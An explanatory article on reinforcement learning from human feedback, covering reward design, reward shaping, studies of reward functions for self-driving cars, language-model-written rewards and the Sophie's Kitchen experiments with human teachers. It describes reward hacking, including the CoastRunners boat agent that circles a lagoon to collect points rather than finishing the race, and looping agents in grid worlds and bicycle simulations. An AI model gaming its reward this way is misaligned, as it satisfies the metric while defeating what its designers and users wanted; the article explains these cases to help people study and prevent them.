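# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Learned Rewards, Engineered Rewards and the Human Side of the Problem

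## What reinforcement learning from human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a rule that scores what the machine does, and the machine learns by trial and error to raise its score. RLHF replaces the written rule with a learned one. People compare examples of the machine's behaviour, such as two video clips of a robot or two answers from a chatbot, and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these judgements, and its predictions become the score.

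Many of the basic techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) come from robotics and control. The method became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025) places RLHF "at the intersection of artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction". Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use and understand computer systems, and how those systems affect them.

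### The reward defines the task

A thermostat, an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The thermostat is the *agent*. At each step it observes a *state*, the temperature of the room, and takes an *action*, turning the heater on or off. The room warms or cools in response, according to physics that the agent cannot change. The agent also receives a numerical *reward*, which is 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, such as "heater on whenever the room is below 70°F". The policy starts out close to random and, over many attempts, shifts towards the actions that brought more reward.

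The agent maximises the total over a whole run, the *return*, and not the reward of any single step. Suppose the room starts at 65°F, gains two degrees per step with the heater on and loses one with it off. Over six steps the policy just described passes through 65, 67, 69, 71, 70 and 69 degrees, for a return of 4. A policy that leaves the heater on throughout overshoots and gets 2. One that never switches it on gets nothing. In general, the learning algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

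$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma\,r(s_2,a_2)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_3,a_3)+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\,r(s_T,a_T)\,\big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward function and $T$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; the sums above use $\gamma=1$, so all steps count equally. The expectation averages over randomness in the environment and in the policy's actions.

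The states, actions and physics describe what can happen, and $r$ alone determines what counts as success. If the target in $r$ were 50°F, the same thermostat would learn to let the room go cold, because nothing in the set-up represents comfort. The reward above leaves out the cost of heating, so the agent has no reason to save energy. This omission does little harm in a thermostat, but in more complicated tasks such gaps lead to *reward hacking*, where an agent scores high on the reward while failing at what its designer wanted.

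The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that a single number can express any goal. His *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, works out the conditions that goals must meet for this to be true, without affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions and relaxes it. The question also applies to RLHF, which changes who supplies the number and how, because in its usual form the agent still maximises one number.

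### Where the reward comes from

An engineer usually writes the reward, as in the thermostat example. This works when someone can measure success. Kaufmann and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily define success with a formula for a robot that helps around the house or a car in city traffic. Even when the criterion is clear, the agent may earn rewards so rarely that it learns little. Engineers then add intermediate rewards for things that usually accompany success, a practice known as *reward shaping*, but the agent may learn to collect those rewards without completing the task.

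A reward can also come from demonstrations. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of finding the reward function that a given optimal behaviour maximises. For a self-driving car, this means using records of human driving to estimate how much weight drivers give to different features of a situation, and then training a policy on the result. The reason to learn a reward function instead of copying the drivers directly is that it is, in Ng and Russell's words, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Copied behaviour may fail when the road changes, but an agent that has the reward function can work out new behaviour.

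Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the method needs good demonstrations, that it struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

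Feedback is easier for people to give, because they only have to judge. Someone in a room may be unable to name a comfortable temperature, let alone run the heating well, but still know which of two afternoons was more pleasant. RLHF builds the reward from such judgments.

In all three approaches, the reward is a stand-in for what the designer wants. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reward models as proxies, introduced so that an agent that maximises them also fulfils the designer's intentions. The practical problem is whether maximising the reward does fulfil those intentions.

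### The loop: query, fit, train, repeat

Kaufmann and colleagues give a generic algorithm for the common case, in which people compare recordings of behaviour:

1. The program picks two pieces of recorded behaviour, close to random at first, and asks a person which is better.
2. It adds the answer to a growing dataset and adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far. The usual link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option.
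3. The agent acts, the reward model scores what it does, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy against those scores.
4. The improved policy behaves differently, which gives the program new recordings to ask about.

With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the state and the complete answer that of the action.

A person could in principle score every action directly, without a reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this impractical because it takes too much effort, the agent has to wait for each score, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. With a reward model, a person answers a limited number of questions and the model scores everything else, so the agent can keep practising without a person present.

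This arrangement has two drawbacks. The reward model changes while the policy learns from it, so the agent's objective keeps shifting. The reward model is also trained to predict people's answers about recorded behaviour, but it is used to steer an agent, possibly into situations that no recording covers. A model that predicts answers well can therefore still produce a poor policy.

Because human answers are expensive, many systems select the questions whose answers are most uncertain, for example those on which several reward models trained in parallel disagree. Such criteria often beat random selection in experiments, but random selection has done about as well in some, and Kaufmann and colleagues regard the choice of criterion as an open question.

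### Kinds of feedback

Comparison is only one kind of human feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and classified the feedback in them along nine dimensions, including whether the person gives it deliberately and whether it concerns a single action or a whole performance. The table follows one of their running examples, a household robot that has to learn its new owners' habits.

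| Kind | Example with a household robot | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The owner prefers today's arrangement of the pillows to yesterday's | Each answer carries little information |
| Rating | The owner gives the cleaning 4 points out of 5 | People must use the scale consistently |
| Critique | Thumbs down for the way the robot handled the duster | The standard of comparison stays unstated |
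| Correction | The owner pushes the robot's arm onto a better path | The person must know how to do it better |
| Advice | "Use a different cleaner on this" | The person must imagine how the alternative would turn out |
| Language | "Don't walk over the carpet with a wet mop" | The system has to interpret the words |
| Implicit signals | The owner grimaces, or cleans the table again afterwards | The meaning is uncertain, though the effort is small |

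No type of feedback in the table is best for every purpose. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people generally find comparisons easier to give than ratings, and that comparisons reduce some of the bias and inconsistency of absolute scores. But each comparison carries so little information that a reward model can learn to reward an accidental feature of the preferred clips instead of what people liked about them. The best type also depends on the person giving the feedback. Ghosal and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the person's choices were highly reliable, and that comparisons were better when the choices were less reliable. Since tiredness can make a person less reliable, the best type of feedback may change as they tire.

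The meaning of a signal also depends on how it was given. Metz and colleagues point out that when a chatbot's users can choose whether to press thumbs up or thumbs down, those who do probably found the answer very good or very bad. The same rating is weaker evidence of a strong reaction when the system asked for it, so a learner that treats the two alike will misinterpret one of them.

### The borders of the field and its name

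Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly as any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement-learning agent. For their survey, they narrow this definition with four criteria. The method must learn a reward model from feedback and train a policy on it. Human feedback must be the only source of truth about the objective, which excludes systems where people supplement an existing reward. The feedback must be interactive and online, which excludes imitation and pure inverse reinforcement learning. Finally, the process must be scalable and asynchronous, so the agent does not have to wait for a person to answer and the person does not have to be constantly present.

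The broad definition and the narrow criteria classify some well-known methods differently. Direct preference optimisation (2023) trains a language model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. It fits the definition but not the first criterion, although the survey allows for it. In TAMER (2009), a trainer scores the agent's actions as it learns. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish it from the more indirect methods they survey, while Lambert begins his history of RLHF with it. The criteria are best read as a way of choosing literature, not as a test of what counts as RLHF.

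Two neighbouring fields overlap with RLHF. The wider one, *interactive reinforcement learning*, covers any agent that learns by interacting with people. If the occupant of the room suggests that the thermostat try heating earlier in the morning, and the written reward stays the same, that is interactive reinforcement learning but not RLHF, because the advice helps the agent with its task but doesn't define the task.

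*Preference-based reinforcement learning* is the older name for learning from relative judgements such as comparisons and rankings. Two groups introduced it independently in 2011. The term "RLHF" appeared about a decade later, in work by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022, and at first it meant the same thing. Christiano and colleagues used the older term in their 2017 paper, which researchers routinely cite as the founding work of RLHF. Some researchers reserve the older term for methods that learn a policy directly, and others do not. Kaufmann and colleagues propose treating RLHF as the general category, which adds critiques, corrections, advice, language and implicit signals to comparisons and rankings. They acknowledge that this is their own reading of current usage.

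Usage of the term has not settled. According to Metz and colleagues, pairwise preferences have become so common that many people take RLHF to mean nothing else. Lambert finds that the name is also coming to cover several overlapping ways of adjusting a language model after its initial training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models* (2025) puts RLHF under a broader heading, "Learning from Rewards", alongside methods in which another model is the judge. A reader told that a system "uses RLHF" may therefore learn little about whether people judged anything, or what they judged. The broad definition at least draws attention to that question, because it defines RLHF by where the objective comes from.

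### What each field asks

The machine learning questions concern fitting, exploration and optimisation. The fitting question is how to choose a reward function when many explain a set of noisy answers equally well. The exploration question is whether the agent should visit situations that look bad because a person's judgement of them would improve the reward model. The optimisation question is how far a policy can be optimised against a learned reward before it exploits the reward model's errors.

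Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers start with the people giving feedback and what they are able to judge. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that annotators of language-model answers favour assertive ones over factual ones, since facts are hard to check without outside help. A better procedure for fitting the reward model would only reproduce that preference more accurately. People also answer differently when they are tired or bored, and the wording and order used in the interface can change their choices. When they judge a video clip, the beginning and end may weigh more in memory than the middle. The usual reward model adds up the rewards for every step of the clip without allowing for this.

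People's beliefs about the machine are the least studied part of the problem. Someone who thinks of feedback as teaching may behave differently from someone who is just doing a task, and the learner has to infer which is the case. It is also unclear whether people can tell if their feedback improved the policy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that research has focused more on how agents learn from people than on how users can evaluate that improvement.

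The two sets of questions sometimes overlap. Some systems ask people to compare the pair of clips for which the reward model's prediction is least certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these are the pairs with the most similar scores, which are also the hardest for a person to tell apart. As a result, people spend their effort on the comparisons they make least reliably. Bıyık and colleagues found that questions chosen to maximise the information expected from an answer are easier for people to answer.

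That example supports the view that RLHF stands between machine learning and HCI, but research practice often falls short of it. Many studies evaluate new algorithms on feedback simulated by a program, which leaves out human fatigue and misunderstanding. Metz and colleagues object that applications of human feedback often disregard human factors altogether. The view therefore needs to be tested on particular cases, from game-playing programs to chatbots. It holds for a case if explaining the outcome requires knowing both how the system learned and optimised its reward and what the people involved could see, meant to say and were willing to do. If either is enough to explain the outcome, the case belongs to a single field.

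## Hand-written rewards: the CoastRunners boat race

CoastRunners is a video game in which players race boats around a course. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play it, using the game's score as the reward and no human feedback. The agent learned to collect points without finishing the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the case in the OpenAI blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) and listed human feedback among the possible remedies.

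### What the boat learned

People who play CoastRunners usually think the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would still reflect the informal goal, and OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle there, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

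Some invented numbers show how circling can score more than finishing the race. Suppose a run lasts 100 seconds and each target is worth 50 points. One boat hits 20 targets and finishes the race as time runs out, scoring 1,000 points. Another takes 10 seconds to reach the lagoon, then circles there, hitting three targets on each 10-second lap. It completes nine laps and scores 9 × 3 × 50 = 1,350 points. An algorithm that maximises the score will make the boat circle if it discovers that strategy.

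The engineer could add a bonus for finishing, which in this example must exceed 350 points. If a run can last 200 seconds, however, the circling boat completes 19 laps and scores 2,850 points, so the bonus must exceed 1,850. To choose a safe bonus, the engineer would have to know about the lagoon in advance. Someone watching the boat can see that it is not racing without knowing this beforehand. Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles, although they did not report testing this.

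The boat race is a case of reward hacking, also called specification gaming. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object that using either term unfairly blames the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed objective. They prefer to speak of loopholes in the reward.

Their paper also gives a way to distinguish a loophole from ordinary bad learning. The engineer compares the return of the undesirable behaviour to that of the same behaviour without the fault. If the undesirable behaviour has the higher return, the reward is probably the problem, and more training would not help. CoastRunners fits this description because the agent outscored people who were trying to race.

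### Why engineers add intermediate rewards

Rewarding only the finish would give the boat no reason to stay in the lagoon, but an untrained agent may never reach the finish. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a grid world, a simple simulated environment made of squares, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Agents rewarded only at the goal reached it in 2.3% of attempts at the end of training, while agents given extra hand-written rewards reached it every time.

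This is reward shaping, and it creates a loophole when the agent can collect an intermediate reward repeatedly without getting closer to the goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not penalising it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) simplify the bicycle's problem to a row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the engineer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. If nothing limits the number of moves, the agent can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

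### Potential-based shaping

A penalty for moving away that equals the reward for moving closer would remove the profit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The engineer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which can represent how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

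$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

In Klassen's row, let the potentials be 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the way to the goal, with $\gamma=1$. A step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, as before, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. The agent loses 2 points on the round trip, the same as before the engineer added any shaping. On any loop, the agent returns to the potential at which it started, so the gains and losses from shaping cancel.

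With discounting, the shaping rewards over a run of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. That amount depends on the starting state and not on what the agent does afterwards. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

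Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the engineer can assume more about the environment. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) showed that in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action, adding potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates. The potential works as a first guess that experience can correct, though a poor guess can still make learning very slow.

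The theorem does not help with CoastRunners, because potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, and that reward is wrong. Suppose an engineer adds a potential equal to the percentage of the course the boat has completed, and sets it to zero at the end of a run. A lap of the lagoon then earns nothing from shaping, but it still earns 150 points from the targets, so circling still beats racing by 1,350 points to 1,000.

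### How experts write rewards

CoastRunners may not be a representative example. To find out how common such mistakes are, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most from leading conferences and journals. They examined ten in detail, usually by corresponding with the researchers who wrote them.

In at least 13 of the 19 publications, the reward included shaping, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of these 13 were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight explicitly separated shaping from the true objective or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy.

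The next test compared a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nine of the ten publications gave enough information to calculate both returns, and seven of these nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. This can happen when the points for progress outweigh the penalty for the collision.

Knox and colleagues measured how much risk a reward function permits by calculating the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful 10-kilometre trip is worth 100 points, a crash halfway −100 and staying parked 0. Driving breaks even when half the trips succeed, which means one crash for every 15 kilometres driven (10 on the successful trip and 5 on the failed one). A car that crashes less often than that earns more by driving than by staying parked.

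Even under the strictest of the nine real reward functions, driving would score higher than not driving at a crash rate per kilometre 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

A practical reason for mild crash penalties is that an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is severe. Knox and colleagues accept this, but argue that the engineer should then set the true penalty separately and raise the training penalty towards it as the agent improves. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design in autonomous driving.

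All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the reward. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then observed 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, as each designed a reward in a one-hour session.

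The task used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They received $40, and $10 more if their agent finished in the top ten.

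A reward of 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of food and water. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

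One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. Being both was worst and received −1. Being hungry but not thirsty received 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry received −0.35. The best policy under this sensible-looking ranking is to stand at the water and drink forever. This earns about 0.3 at nearly every step, whereas an agent that walks to the food risks becoming thirsty as well as hungry, with a penalty of 1 per step. As in the lagoon, the agent earns more by collecting a modest reward indefinitely than by pursuing the goal.

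Booth and colleagues think the invalid rewards came mainly from people judging how good each state was by itself. In the sessions, 83% of participants did this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The algorithm adds up all the reward the agent receives, so a ranking of states does not determine what the agent will learn. The same misunderstanding could affect human feedback, since a person who scores a robot's actions one by one may also be judging each action separately.

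The second problem was overfitting, where a reward works with one algorithm or setting and fails with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions on the food-and-water task and ranked them by the results. When they changed only the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.04 to 0.12). In the sessions, 15 of 22 participants submitted a reward that did much worse than another they had tried when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is strict, because participants were trying to make a single combination of reward and algorithm work.

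Both studies are narrow, since one covers driving research up to about 2020 and the other a single toy task. Still, half the participants got the objective wrong on the toy task, which was far easier than most real ones. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn, so that changes to the second do not alter the first.

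### Where written rewards work well

The same evidence also shows that written rewards have the advantage of being checkable before training. Because each reward was a formula, Knox and colleagues could find the faults in nine driving rewards with arithmetic, without training a car. An engineer who finds such a fault can change the responsible line and retrain. A learned reward model is usually a neural network, and it is harder to tell from its parameters why one behaviour scores higher than another.

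Written rewards also take little effort to apply. In *ROOT*, a study of simulated robots (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), each training run lasted between 20 million and about 98 million steps. No person could score that many steps, but a program can, and it applies the same standard to all of them. A learned reward model can too, but only after people have supplied the judgements to train it.

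These advantages matter most when success is easy to measure, as with reaching a position or keeping to a speed. Programs that check mathematical answers or run tests on code offer a similar advantage in training language models. When success is harder to measure, replacing a formula with human feedback does not remove the risk of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces reward hacking to both learned and engineered rewards.

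### When a language model writes the reward

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly given the job of writing reward code to language models. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of a simulated environment, and asked it for a reward function in Python. The system works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
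2. The system trains an agent with each working candidate and measures its success at the task.
3. GPT-4 receives the best candidate with a summary of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds. The resulting rewards matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 robot tasks. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the training settings had been chosen to suit their rewards. But Eureka could try up to 400 candidates per task and select among them with the same measure of success used in the comparison. The result shows what a large automated search can do when a good measure already exists.

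Rewards written by language models can have the same kinds of loopholes as hand-written ones. In Wang and colleagues' key-and-door task, a language model wrote a reward that included 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect these points and reached the goal in about 5% of attempts. Wang and colleagues then let the model revise its code up to three times, using the results of short training runs and warnings about common mistakes. The table gives average success rates on four of their grid-world tasks.

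| Task | Reward for success only | Model's first reward | Model's revised reward | Reward written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Find the way through a corridor with a locked room | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a room without touching lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal in one of four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

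Revision helped most on the first two tasks, where the agent had to complete several steps in order. On the last two, the plain reward had the highest average, although results varied widely between training runs. Some of the gain on the first two tasks came from the warnings, which contained the researchers' knowledge of how rewards fail. Without them, revision achieved only 11.5% on the corridor task. When Wang and colleagues gave the first attempt the same guidance as the revisions, they found no statistically reliable benefit from revising, across three language models and two tasks.

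People therefore still supply much of what these systems need. Someone describes the task and provides an environment whose variables the code can use. *MLREF* (2026), for example, gives the model the role of "reward engineer" and asks it to build the reward from such variables. In Eureka, people also supply the measure of success that the system uses to select among candidate rewards. If an engineer supplied the CoastRunners score as that measure, the search would favour reward code that led to more points, and the boat could end up circling in the lagoon again.

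Some tasks have no good measure of success, so Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the automatic summary with a person's written comments. They used such comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run, then showed 20 people videos of this agent and one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the agent that had learned from the comments, which ran more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait.

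Ma and colleagues call this a form of RLHF. It fits the broad definition because a person's judgement shaped the objective, but it involves no reward model trained on human answers. People's comments changed the reward, but it remained a program that an engineer could read. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) lists this readability among the main advantages of model-written rewards.

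More recent systems also use a model to do part of the watching. *RDA* (2026) describes an agent that divides an instruction into subtasks, writes a reward for each, and revises the subtasks and rewards after analysing what the trained policies do. In Sadikoglu and colleagues' system, ROOT, a model that can interpret video looks for differences between the robot's movement and the user's description. Their example is a four-legged robot that should trot but pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. A reward for speed stays high because the robot moves forward, but anyone watching can see that it is not trotting.

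Human evaluators preferred ROOT's results to those of earlier systems in 51% to 63% of comparisons, and the lower end of that range is barely better than chance. The automatic measures also conflicted in some cases. When the task was to make a simulated robot crawl sideways like a crab, a video model gave ROOT the highest rating, 4.44 out of 5, and gave 2.72 to Text2Reward, an earlier system that also writes reward code. But Text2Reward scored 65% to ROOT's 48% on a measure based on the robot's contact with the ground. Even someone who knows what kind of crawl they wanted still has to decide which measure to trust.

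## People as teachers of a robot: Sophie's Kitchen

Engineers wrote the rewards in the boat race and the driving studies before training began. In Sophie's Kitchen, a video game from the MIT Media Lab, players supplied the rewards by mouse while a simulated robot learned to bake a cake. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) used the game to test whether a learning algorithm can treat a reward from a person like any other reward, as designers of earlier trainable robots and game characters had assumed.

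### The kitchen and the learner

The robot, Sophie, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. To bake the cake, it has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states. Some of them, such as having eggs in the oven, are disasters that end the attempt and lose Sophie 1 point.

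Sophie learns by Q-learning, which stores for each action in each state an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and chooses well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)$$

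The learning rate α, which sets how far the estimate moves at each update, was 0.3, and the discount factor γ was 0.75. Sophie picked at random among the actions with the highest estimates.

A player could drag the mouse up or down at any moment to send any reward from −1 to 1 while the robot kept working. Players could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object. The algorithm treated every reward alike, and Thomaz and colleagues recorded the clicks only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

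Eighteen people with a fairly wide range of experience in machine learning took part. They were told that they could only send Sophie feedback, not instructions. They trained the robot for as long as they thought necessary, then received between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the task it could do alone. All but one succeeded. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, their strategies greatly affected how long it took.

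### What people meant by their rewards

Reinforcement learning assumes that a reward concerns the current state or the action just taken. Players who used rewards this way would have clicked on the objects Sophie had just handled, but eight of the 18 players did so for fewer than half of their object rewards.

Thomaz and colleagues then looked at moments when Sophie faced the shelf with an empty bowl or tray on it. Leaving an empty bowl on the shelf doesn't help make a cake, so a positive reward for it makes sense only as a suggestion to use the bowl next. Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards. In interviews, many confirmed that they used object rewards to point to the next object, and some added that it didn't seem to work.

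The formula shows why it didn't. Suppose Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf, and the player gives the bowl a reward of 1, hoping that Sophie will pick it up. If all the estimates are still zero, the estimate for putting down the eggs rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at 0. The reward has made Sophie more likely to put down the eggs, not to pick up the bowl. Researchers had long studied rewards that arrive late, but the standard model did not allow for a reward for something the agent is about to do.

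The players also gave more praise than criticism, with 69.8% of rewards positive on average. Most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, so Sophie's improvement cannot explain the imbalance. Several said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on negative rewards because the robot did not visibly react to them. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

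Reinforcement learning usually treats the scale as symmetrical, so a reward of −0.5 cancels one of 0.5. A generous player can therefore create the same kind of loophole as the engineer who rewarded the bicycle for riding towards its goal. If the player gives 1 point for picking up the flour and −0.5 for putting it back, the robot gains half a point each time it does both, as long as the player keeps responding this way.

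The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall as people got used to the task. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session, and by the third quarter many players were sending about one reward for every action. In interviews, players said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping even when nothing changed immediately. Many described Sophie as learning in stages. This describes Q-learning fairly well, because the results of fairly random exploration often become visible only when the agent starts again after a failure. Players also noticed that clicking on objects made no difference, and many stopped doing it.

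These rewards changed with the player's beliefs about the learner, whereas an ordinary reward function stays the same throughout training. The rewards also came later than was ideal, because Q-learning benefits more from rewards early in training.

The evidence for guidance is the strongest of the three results, because the players' clicks match their own accounts. But the interface may have encouraged guidance by inviting comments about objects without explaining how the robot would use those comments. The explanation for the rising number of rewards rests mainly on interviews. A software error also interrupted four sessions, so some analyses include only 13 people.

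### Changing the robot to suit its teachers

Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), describes several revised versions of the game. In one, players still sent rewards with the left mouse button, but could now use the right button to mark an object for Sophie to use next. The robot paused before each action, and if the player marked an object, it chose an action involving that object. Guidance could then influence the next action without changing the estimate for the previous one. Players who could give guidance taught the task in fewer actions, with fewer failed attempts and an earlier first success. *Learning from Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* extends the idea to TAMER, an algorithm built to learn from human reward. The redesigned algorithm also accepts feedback on actions the robot intends but has not yet taken, so a trainer can object before the robot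 does any damage.

Another version changed how Sophie responded to criticism. Thomaz reasoned that praise means only that the last action was good, while criticism can also mean that the robot should correct the result. After a reward below −0.25, Sophie reversed its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. The algorithm still used the negative reward to update its estimates. The table compares this version with the standard one, using data from 97 people who played online.

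| Average per player | Standard version | Version that reverses actions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | −37% |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 | −40% |
| Actions up to the first success | 208.9 | 164.9 | −21% |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 | −13% |
| All actions during training | 255.7 | 224.2 | −12% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the last. The reduction in failures would matter most for a physical robot, which mistakes can damage.

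Thomaz also made the robot's uncertainty visible. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each of its highest-rated actions. It acted quickly when it had one clear favourite, but spent several seconds looking around when it rated several actions about equally high. With this behaviour, players gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more candidate actions, up from 36% without it. The share they gave when Sophie had three or fewer candidates fell from 85% to 79%. (Moments with exactly three candidates count in both categories.) The changes are modest and concern when people gave guidance, not how fast the robot learned from it.

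A test with a physical robot, Leonardo, found a larger benefit from visible cues. Participants taught it the names of three buttons and then asked it to switch them all on. In one condition, the robot looked at the button a person pointed to and showed confusion through its face and posture. In the other, it moved only when the task required it to. In sessions with at least two errors, the task took an average of 112 seconds with the cues and 293 seconds without them. People who could see the robot looking at the wrong button corrected the mistake at once or taught it the name of that button instead. Each condition had only nine people, and the difference across all sessions was not statistically significant.

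Cues like these help a teacher see what the learner is doing now, but not whether the feedback has improved it. *Assessing Policy Updates* describes an experiment on this problem with 280 online participants. They corrected an agent's actions in a grid world, and the system switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Participants, who had been warned that an update could make the agent worse, then chose between the old policy and the new one.

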